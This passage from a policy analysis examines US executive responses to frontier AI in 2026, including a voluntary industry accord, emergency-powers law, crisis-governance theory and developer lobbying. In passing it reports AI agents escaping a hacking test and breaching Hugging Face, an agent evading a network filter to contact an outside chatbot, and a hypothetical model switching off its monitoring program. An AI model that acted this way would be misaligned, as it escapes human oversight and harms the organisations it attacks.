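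Those cases were easy to prove because membership is a matter of record. Under the accord, the FTC could as easily prove a case against a developer that advertised an external audit it never commissioned, but it would struggle to prove one against a developer whose controls turned out to be less "robust" than promised. Missing a target is not deceptive in itself, so the commission would have to show that the company never meant to meet it or falsely claimed afterwards that it had. A developer could avoid much of this risk by not mentioning the accord to customers.

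The penalty may also come late. The commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook came under such an order in 2012 for breaking its privacy promises to users. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, a gap of seven years in which a frontier developer might release a dozen models.

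On 30 September, the day after the signing, an official confirmed an FTC inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The commission can demand internal documents in an investigation, so its staff could compare what a developer tells the public about its controls with what its engineers tell each other. Journalists have no such power, and the accord does not give it to the task force.

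Ferguson leads the commission that is investigating the companies and also helps run the task force that seeks their cooperation. Holding both roles may help him see where voluntary reporting fails. It could also make a company suspect, rightly or wrongly, that how it treats the task force will affect the inquiry.

Investors can also enforce some promises. Google's parent, Meta, Nvidia and, since November, Anthropic have listed shares, so their shareholders or the SEC could sue over a false statement to investors about an external audit. The board committee may matter more, because Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets shareholders sue directors who make no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk. In 2019 its supreme court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because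 the board had no system for overseeing food safety. An AI developer's directors will find it harder to claim ignorance if a committee has received the auditor's reports. The threat is still weak, since these suits rarely succeed and directors who respond sensibly to a bad report have little to fear.

### Supporters and critics

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance has said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Clayton wants candid talks that keep the government informed without holding developers back. Kupor argues that slowing down at home would not stop other countries from advancing, and says there is no "magical kill switch". The companies have their own reasons to like the accord, which Zuckerberg called "a significant positive step".

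The best argument for the accord is that it could put auditors in six companies within about three months, far sooner than a new statute and the rulemaking after it could. Congress could later write into law whatever had worked.

Critics doubt that the task force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy backed by authority from Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or just good publicity. In a Quinnipiac University poll around the time of the signing, 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees a retreat, because Trump set up government scrutiny of new models in June and then endorsed "self-policing" in September.

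That contrast is slightly overstated, since the June scheme was also voluntary and still exists. Trahan's objection is harder to answer, because a company that regrets its promise can hire a less demanding auditor or stop hiring one, and the government could respond only under some other law. The accord is most likely to work at companies that would have accepted audits anyway, and developers outside the six have made no commitment under it.

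## What crises change

The six companies signed the accord after a summer in which AI agents got into other organisations' computers without permission. Executive branches often act on a risk only after an incident like this. A crisis can make officials more willing to act and, separately, give them more legal power.

Suppose a hacker uses a frontier model to shut down hospital computers across Ohio. A president who had dismissed pre-release testing might demand it the next morning under existing laws. His legal power would grow only if he declared an emergency that activated special statutes, Congress passed a new law, or judges began to read old laws more broadly.

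### Whether legislatures and courts give way

The law professors Posner and Vermeule argue in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) that legislators and judges have little choice but to let the executive manage a serious crisis. They take the idea from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist of the 1920s and 1930s who joined the Nazi party. Schmitt thought that legislatures and courts "come too late". Before a crisis, legislators lack the motive and the information to prepare for it. Once it has begun, they cannot run the response, so they delegate. Courts hear cases about the response months or years afterwards.

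Their evidence comes from comparing the responses to the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. Congress authorised military force a week after the attacks and passed the Patriot Act after 45 days. In the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve rescued failing firms under a 1932 statute, and within about two weeks of the Treasury's request, Congress authorised it to spend $700 billion. The Supreme Court first ruled on the merits of a counterterrorism case in 2004. When it ruled against the government in 2006 and 2008, it required more legal process but did not order anyone's release.

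The same events also give grounds for objecting to Posner and Vermeule's view. Congress gave President Bush less than he asked for in 2001, and the House voted down the first version of the 2008 rescue. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a review of Posner and Vermeule's later book, describes a White House meeting at which officials explained that the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority. As the meeting ended, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee and begged the Speaker of the House for legislation. He would have had little reason to do that if the law did not constrain him. Posner and Vermeule could reply that Congress gave him the money eight days later.

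Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020), in *The Bound Executive*, surveyed more than 100 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that courts, legislatures and local governments often constrained national leaders. They think Schmitt's account suits security crises better than pandemics, because pandemics move slowly, information is scattered, and local officials do much of the work. An AI crisis would fit neither type well, because it could move as fast as an attack, but the developer would know the most about its own model. The president might therefore need the developer's help more urgently than Congress's.

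Statistical studies of the courts partly support Posner and Vermeule. In *Voting For The President*, Howell and Ahmed (2012) studied Supreme Court cases involving the federal government from 1933 to 2007. In the statutory cases that most directly concerned the president, justices were 15 percentage points more likely to side with the government during major wars. War made no measurable difference in constitutional cases. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* found that the justices curtailed rights more in wartime, but only in cases unrelated to the war. An earlier study of federal appeals courts, which Howell and Ahmed discuss, found that judges were more likely to rule against the government in wartime.

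If the Supreme Court's pattern holds, a wartime government should do better arguing that an export statute covers hosted models than claiming that the Constitution lets the president seize one. Among the lower courts in 2026, the D.C. Circuit cited the war with Iran when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, but Judge Lin blocked related measures during the same war.

### Events that focus attention

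Posner and Vermeule explain what happens once everyone agrees there is a crisis. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland asked which events produce that agreement, comparing the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

He calls an event potentially "focusing" if it meets these conditions, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, set out:

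- it is sudden and relatively rare
- it does harm or reveals that harm is possible
- the harm is concentrated in a place or a community
- policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

John Kingdon, who coined the term "policy window", thought that policy changes when a problem gets attention while a proposal is ready and the politics are favourable. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

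Many such events change very little. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. They also cite research suggesting that a single event rarely leads to change, which tends to follow several similar ones. Another weakness of the theory is that nobody can tell in advance how much an event will focus attention. Birkland concedes this and so writes of "potential" focusing events. The theory is therefore better at explaining past reforms than at predicting the next one.

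### Powers that outlast the emergency

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises make governments permanently larger, a pattern he called a ratchet. The public demands action, and officials take on new powers. They hide part of the cost by commanding people instead of taxing them, for example by drafting soldiers instead of paying volunteers more. When the emergency ends, officials give up some of the new powers but keep others, because the new agencies have staff and clients to defend them and the public has got used to a bigger state.

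Spending data partly support him. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined US figures since 1800 and clearly identified ratchets only for the First World War and the Great Depression. Even those coincided with a lasting change in the growth rate of government, which may have had other causes. Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2004), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, found a long-run effect of about 2 per cent of GDP in rich countries between 1975 and 1998, because governments only partly reversed in good years the spending they had added in recessions.

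Spending is a poor measure of executive power over AI, though, because a government can take a model off the market with a letter that costs it almost nothing.

The evidence is mixed on whether legal powers gained in a crisis last. Howell and Ahmed found that the Supreme Court's support for presidents fell at the end of a war nearly as much as it had risen at the start. All fifty state governors used emergency powers during the pandemic, and many legislatures then took some of those powers away. But dozens of national emergencies declared under one 1977 statute remain in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than forty years ago. Powers seem to last longest when they are easy to renew and few voters notice. Lutnick's licence requirement for Anthropic's models ended after 18 days, but the company's promise to give government testers early access stayed in place after that.

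### What a declared emergency adds

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency must publish the declaration, send it to Congress and name the statutes he intends to use. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. The act itself gives him no powers, but a declaration activates well over a hundred provisions in other laws.

Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so ending one usually takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to fund a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

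The provision most relevant to AI is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute used to impose the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. The president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The orders below are hypothetical, except where the second column gives a precedent.

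| Order | How well IEEPA supports it |
|---|---|
| Americans may not do business with a foreign developer that helps a hostile army attack US networks | Well. Blocking such dealings is the act's usual purpose, although a ban on reading the model's answers might fail |
| Americans may not invest in Chinese developers of very large models | Well. The Treasury began restricting such investments in January 2025 |
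| US cloud companies must identify foreign customers who train large models | Fairly well. The Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in 2024 |
| A US developer must cut off foreign users of a hosted model | Doubtfully, because the act exempts "informational materials" |
| A US developer may not release a model to Americans until the government has tested it | Badly, unless the threat is substantially foreign and a foreigner has an interest in the property |

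In 2020 Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked him, partly because the law exempts informational materials and TikTok's users share information and art. A developer whose model writes text and code for foreign users could make a similar argument.

For the order in the last row, government lawyers could point out that large US developers have foreign shareholders. That might satisfy the requirement of a foreign interest, but the lawyers would still have to identify a foreign threat. They could identify one if a Chinese intelligence service were about to steal a model's weights, but they would have great difficulty if a model had escaped from a test in California and attacked a company in New York.

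A president may not need to declare a new emergency for cyber threats, because the one President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyber attacks has been renewed every year. But in June 2025 President Trump limited the sanctions under it to foreign persons, so they would not apply to an American developer unless he changed the order again.

### What the tariff ruling leaves of these powers

Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits to justify the tariffs. In *Learning Resources*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the word "regulate" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not cover taxes, and noted that the government could not name any statute in which it did. The majority also observed that IEEPA uses the same verb for exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

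The ruling does not affect most of the orders in the table. The majority described IEEPA's verbs as covering actions such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions, which are the actions a president would want to take against a foreign developer. A president could not use the act to charge American developers a fee for each foreign customer.

The effect on more ambitious orders is harder to predict. Chief Justice Roberts gave weight to the fact that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the statute's half-century. A developer could likewise argue that no president had used it to require a licence for releasing a model domestically. Roberts also refused to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine, quoting Justice Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But he spoke for only three justices on that point, and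 the three dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to the tariffs, so no majority has settled whether an emergency loosens it.

A president can also gain a lot by using a power before a court rules that he lacks it. The government collected more than $200 billion in tariffs before it lost in court, according to The Regulatory Review. Importers can seek refunds, but a developer that kept a model off the market for a year under an invalid order would have no comparable remedy, because its rivals would have overtaken the model by then.

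### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. The company said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. Nobody is known to have been hurt, but the announcement met most of Birkland's conditions because it was sudden, it revealed a possible harm, and officials and the public heard of it at about the same time.

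The Commerce Department signed testing agreements with three more developers 28 days after the Mythos announcement, though Mythos may not have been the reason. The executive order on voluntary testing is more clearly linked to the model. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports that Mythos partly inspired an earlier draft of the order, which Trump declined to sign on 21 May. He signed a revised version on 2 June, 56 days after the announcement.

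In substance, the order suited the danger fairly well because it aimed to give defenders a head start with the next such model. It also set up a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of power grids and hospitals could find and fix software flaws together. Its testing provisions were weak because they were voluntary. Mythos made the administration more willing to act but gave it no new legal power.

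### The breach of Hugging Face

This time there was an actual victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had got into its systems. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents, which had escaped from a test of their hacking skills, were probably responsible.

The executive responded publicly more slowly than it had after Mythos. Officials met developers on 4 August, but to discuss the framework that the June order had already required. The accord came 75 days after the disclosure, and the Super Intelligence Force came after 80. By then the breach was one of several incidents. MeriTalk connects the task force's work on incident reporting to the whole series, which fits the research suggesting that change follows repeated events more often than single ones.

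The response addressed the right subject, since the accord calls for company controls meant to stop such a break-in. Under mandatory incident reporting, which the task force was considering in October, officials would learn of a breach before they read about it in the press. But by early December, 140 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, no company had a new legal duty.

The government had been much tougher in June, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market within a day of hearing about a jailbreak. On the public evidence, that jailbreak did far less damage than the July attack on Hugging Face, so the response was not proportionate to the harm. This was partly because Fable was on sale around the world and officials could restrict it as an export. The July attack was over before anyone outside could have stopped it, and export licensing does not obviously apply to a test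 inside an American company. OpenAI also investigated the breach and published a report, while officials believed, fairly or not, that Anthropic had refused to cooperate.

### The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research

A case from biology shows what an executive can do when it controls the funding. On 19 June 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. In the following weeks, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington. The CDC also admitted that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with a deadly bird flu virus and shipped it to another laboratory.

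On 17 October, 120 days after the first announcement, the White House paused new federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research, experiments that give a virus new abilities. The pause applied to work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or help them spread through the air. Officials could impose it without a new statute because they were deciding what the government would pay for, but they could only ask privately funded researchers to stop.

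The pause halted 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health later let about ten continue. On 19 December 2017, after three years and two months, officials replaced the pause with a special review of proposed experiments.

The 2014 accidents involved failed sterilisation, bad record-keeping and contamination, and none arose from gain-of-function research. Critics had been trying to restrict that research since 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets, and the accidents gave them a chance to do so. This is how Kingdon would expect reform to happen. The pause was still a reasonable response to the accidents, because if the CDC could mishandle anthrax, another good laboratory could mishandle an enhanced flu virus. But it did little about the mistakes, which called for better procedures in every laboratory that handled dangerous pathogens.

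| Trigger | Main executive measure | Days | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos announcement, April 2026 | Order on voluntary testing | 56 | No developer |
| Fable jailbreak, June 2026 | Export licence letter | 1 | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Accord on internal controls | 75 | Signatories, by promise only |
| Laboratory accidents, June–October 2014 | Funding pause | 120 | Researchers with affected federal funding |

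A funding pause would work badly on frontier AI. It could stop a university laboratory that depends on federal grants, but large developers pay for their training runs with private money.

### Whether rules written in a crisis are worse

Five days after Trump called off the May signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, warned that unless the White House set considered rules now through an orderly process, it would improvise them in a panic when a serious threat arrived. Seventeen days after their article, Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter, which was written within a day of the first report and had doubtful legal authority.

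The aftermath of September 11 offers stronger evidence for their view. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that local emergency services performed reasonably well that day. Congress nevertheless moved the federal disaster agency, FEMA, into a new department that focused too heavily on terrorism, and the country became worse at handling natural disasters. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress had to give FEMA back some of the functions it had taken away. But Birkland dates FEMA's decline to before the attacks and accepts that Katrina might have overwhelmed a better agency. *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, published in Law & Liberty, makes a related complaint that officials improvised one rescue after another without settling on clear principles.

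Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in response to a disaster, yet the law substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. Long preparation does not guarantee that a rule will last. BIS had years of experience with chip controls when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, but the next administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply.

The comparison is also biased because governments tend to write emergency rules for difficult problems, so some of those rules would have failed however long officials had worked on them. If Posner and Vermeule are right that legislators lack the motive to prepare, waiting for calm deliberation may mean having no rule at all.

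Frazier and Rozenshtein's argument is therefore strongest as a case for having drafts ready. Trump could sign the June order twelve days after calling off the first ceremony because officials already had a text. The order did not prevent the improvised letter ten days later, because the testing framework did not yet exist and the order included no procedure for a dangerous model already on sale. A useful draft would specify who may ask for a withdrawal in that case, what evidence they must show the developer, which statute applies if the developer refuses, and how many days the restriction lasts unless officials justify it again.

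## How developers shape executive policy

Companies that build frontier models help write the policy that governs them. They tell officials what their models can do, talk to the president, exchange staff with the government and spend money on lobbying and elections. They can also appeal to the president's wish to stay ahead of China. In 2026 their objections delayed an executive order and shortened its review period, and one company drafted the September accord. Despite this influence, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market in June.

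### Knowledge and access to models

Officials usually learn what a new model can do from the company that built it. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and shared it with the government. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model's cyber capabilities, according to LatestLY's *Trump Calls off Plans to Sign Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*.

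A developer can steer policy by choosing what to tell officials. Suppose Larkspur reports that Heron found 400 flaws in banking software, but does not mention that Heron twice switched off a monitoring program. Officials would probably write rules about cyber attacks and none about loss of control. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were mostly about hacking, which may be one reason the June order covers only cyber capabilities.

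Governments can check some of what developers tell them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, like OpenAI, found it almost as capable as Mythos. He adds that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have the intelligence agencies' classified information or advanced cyber skills.

### Direct contact with the president

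Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main author of the September accord. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and administration officials helped shape the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

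Zuckerberg described the accord as something "the whole industry could come to". An agreement meant for the whole industry will tend to include only what the least willing signatory can accept, which may be why the accord has no penalties.

Political events can quickly make this kind of access less valuable. In early November the White House canceled a panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang. In *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, Rowe (2026) connects the decision to the midterm elections, in which Democrats made large gains and many candidates ran against the AI industry.

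### People who move between industry and government

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March 2026. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* reports that the president's science adviser, the White House staff secretary and the national cyber director briefed Sacks on the draft order about testing models two months after he left. People also move from government to AI companies. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that OpenAI hired a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy.

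The government has good reason to recruit from industry because few other people understand frontier models. An industry background doesn't determine what someone will do in office. Scott Kupor wants outside checks on companies' safety work, although the founders of his old firm, Andreessen Horowitz, finance campaigns against strict AI rules. Ties to a company that is out of favour can also end a government career, as they did for Collin Burns at CAISI.

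### Lobbying

Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government, so this channel is the easiest to measure. Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The table shows what each company spent on lobbying on all subjects. Most of the figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, some of them as reported in Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* and by Raw Story.

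| Company | 2025, $ million | April–June 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 3 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | just under 3 | 1.2 |

In the following quarter, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic spent about $5.6 million in the first nine months of 2026, nearly twice its total for 2025.

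Much of this lobbying concerned executive action. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on export controls and on the order that renamed AI "super intelligence". OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for frontier models and on antitrust protection for companies that share information. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) lists rules for releasing new models among the main subjects of lobbying after the government restricted Fable in June. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the *Financial Times* that companies wanted government support as much as they wanted to deter regulation.

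Lobbying spending is a poor measure of influence. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in each of the first three quarters of 2026 but had much worse relations with the administration. The sums are also tiny compared with the billions that Anthropic estimated a full government ban would cost it. The disclosures also leave out some of the most effective contacts. Under federal law, employees generally count as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time lobbying, so a chief executive who occasionally phones the president does not have to register.

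### Campaign money

The AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, raised $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which wants stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

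The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote his state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. The Leading the Future network spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary in June.

| Network | Spent | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
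| Public First | more than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The success rates aren't a fair comparison, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. An analysis by *The Intercept* found that the two largest networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

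Political spending did not reliably win elections or secure candidates' loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Employees can also restrain a company's leaders. Brockman had promised Leading the Future a second $25 million, but withdrew the pledge after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

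Most of this money went to congressional races, so its effect on the president is indirect. NDTV Profit notes that blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one, because a bill needs the approval of the House, the Senate and normally the president. As long as Congress passes nothing, executive action remains the main federal response to frontier models, and a company that dislikes it may need to persuade only the president. Musk spent more than $445 million in total on the 2026 elections. A president whose party receives such sums has a reason to listen to the donor, although nobody has shown that a donation bought any particular decision on AI.

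### The wish to stay ahead of China

Developers who oppose a safety measure can argue that it will help China, and President Trump is receptive to that argument. When he called off the May signing, he said the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

How much a review sets American developers back depends on the size of their lead. If they were six months ahead, a 90-day hold on each release would use up half of that lead, and a 30-day hold would use up a sixth. The actual loss would be smaller, because a developer can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one.

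Supporters of testing also cited the rivalry with China. Mint reports that some officials wanted a review process because China might otherwise use newly released American models to attack American infrastructure. Concern about Chinese use of American models can also count against a developer, as when officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

### The signing that Trump called off

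On Wednesday 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air.

The draft was mild. Like the order Trump later signed, it made testing voluntary and ruled out licensing, but it let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days.

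It had support inside and outside the government. Kahn reports that OpenAI and Anthropic favoured it, and Frazier and Rozenshtein count Bessent among its reported backers. More than 60 of Trump's political allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just asked him to go further and make testing compulsory. In a poll of Republican voters that the Future of Life Institute published the day after the cancellation, 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release. The institute campaigns for such rules, so readers should treat its figures with some caution, but other polls found that most Republicans feared the effects of AI.

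Accounts differ on who changed Trump's mind. Most agree on Sacks's role. He had told officials that week that he could accept the order, though he wanted a shorter review, but on Thursday morning he phoned Trump without telling the White House staff. *The Washington Post* first reported that Musk and Zuckerberg had also called before the decision. Musk denied it, and Meta said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). Semafor describes a broader effort that reached the president through economic advisers and the vice president's staff.

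Sacks made three main objections, which Mint sets out with the officials' side of the argument:

- Companies would feel they had to get clearance, whatever the order said. The draft's answer was the clause against licensing.
- Reviews could hold up small updates to existing models. Officials said that the order covered only frontier models.
- A later president could use the system more harshly. Officials replied that a later president would not be bound by the order anyway.

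The last reply is legally correct, but it does not answer part of the objection. A successor who wanted compulsory testing would inherit a working benchmark, trained staff and companies used to handing over their models. Sacks's first objection also had some force, because companies did come to feel that summer that they needed approval. But the pressure came mainly from the export letter to Anthropic, which did not depend on the order and which Sacks defended.

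Trump may have already wanted to do what the callers argued for. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said that Trump "just hates regulation".

He signed the revised order twelve days later, which cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Mondaq interprets this as a compromise between officials who worried about national security and those who opposed regulation. Some companies had asked for 14 days, so they got 60 days of the 76-day reduction they wanted. The concession was smaller than it looks, because both versions set a maximum for voluntary access, so a developer could have offered 14 days under either.

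The objectors stopped the ceremony in one morning, but the policy was back within two weeks, still with its classified benchmark and trusted partners. They had more influence over the timing and details than over whether the government would act, because Mythos had given officials a reason to act that objections by phone could not remove.

### Developers that ask for binding rules

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI asked for much more: a binding national safety framework, compulsory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Anthropic called the order "an important step" and later that month said the government should have statutory power to block unsafe releases. Semafor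 reports that OpenAI was also seeking regulation by the states, with the White House's consent.

Other companies and investors wanted fewer requirements. Andreessen and Horowitz financed the campaign for light regulation, and Zuckerberg preferred the voluntary accord. A company and its executives can also support conflicting policies. OpenAI asked for mandatory testing in the same year that its president gave $25 million to a group that opposes strict rules.

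Sceptics reply that large companies ask for regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. If compulsory tests and audits cost $10 million per model, that would be 0.05 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, and 25 per cent for a start-up that earns $40 million. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI's proposal reflects both real safety concerns and business interests, because compulsory reviews could also shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

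The argument explains some of the disagreement, since Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that might have to pay for such tests. It does not explain why Meta, which could easily afford them, has resisted binding rules. The burden on small companies depends on how officials draft the rule. Biden's reporting duty started at 10^26 training operations, a scale almost no start-up could afford. A threshold like that would put most of the cost on the companies that asked for the rule. Whatever a company's motive, officials still have to judge whether testing would catch dangerous models at a reasonable cost.

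### When the government overrode a developer

Several decisions in 2026 went against companies with money and access. Trump did not let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, and the Commerce Department forced Fable off the market. The White House also opposed Anthropic's first plan to give more organisations access to Mythos, but that objection did not last. On 2 June, Anthropic announced it would expand access from about 50 organisations to about 200.

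Kahn notes that officials scrutinized OpenAI less than its rival when it widened access to GPT-5.5, although tests had found that model nearly as capable as Mythos. There may have been good reasons for the difference, but it is also what one would expect if a company's standing with the administration affected how officials treated it.

A developer can also use its influence against another developer. Amazon reported a jailbreak before the action against Fable. Amazon competes with Anthropic in selling AI models, but it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and had little to gain from the shutdown. The episode still shows that officials who rely on companies for information may find it hard to tell a serious warning from a complaint about a competitor.

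### What developers did without an order

Developers also held back models and paused training in 2026 without any known government order. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe that summer's pauses, which came after the companies' own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after one of its agents got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

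| 2026 | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic keeps Mythos from the public | Anthropic |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline | Commerce Department, by letter |
| June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest planned run | OpenAI |
| August | Anthropic reports that it paused its riskier training for several weeks | Anthropic |
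| September | OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI |
| September | Meta says it delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns | Meta |

US officials restricted the release of finished models. The companies went further than required by also pausing training, which neither the June order nor the export letter covered. The European Union's AI Act requires safety tests and incident reports for the most powerful models, but no government is known to have ordered any of these training pauses.

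Sacks had used this kind of restraint as an argument against government review. In May he said approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. That was a fair description of Anthropic and OpenAI at the time, but the argument depends on every developer making the same choice. A company that pauses by choice also decides when the pause ends, and outsiders have few ways to check whether it has fixed the problem. Companies can also change their voluntary policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

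These pauses came under some government pressure. By September the Federal Trade Commission was examining the industry and a senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, which gave companies reason to show that they could restrain themselves.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on 12 September that restraint by individual companies was not enough. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside each developer, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", while Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

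Companies that followed Amodei's second proposal would risk antitrust suits unless the president approved their agreement under the Defense Production Act. The accord that Trump and the six companies signed seventeen days after the essay calls for outside auditors and does not mention the pace of development.

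## What legislation adds, and the order against state AI laws

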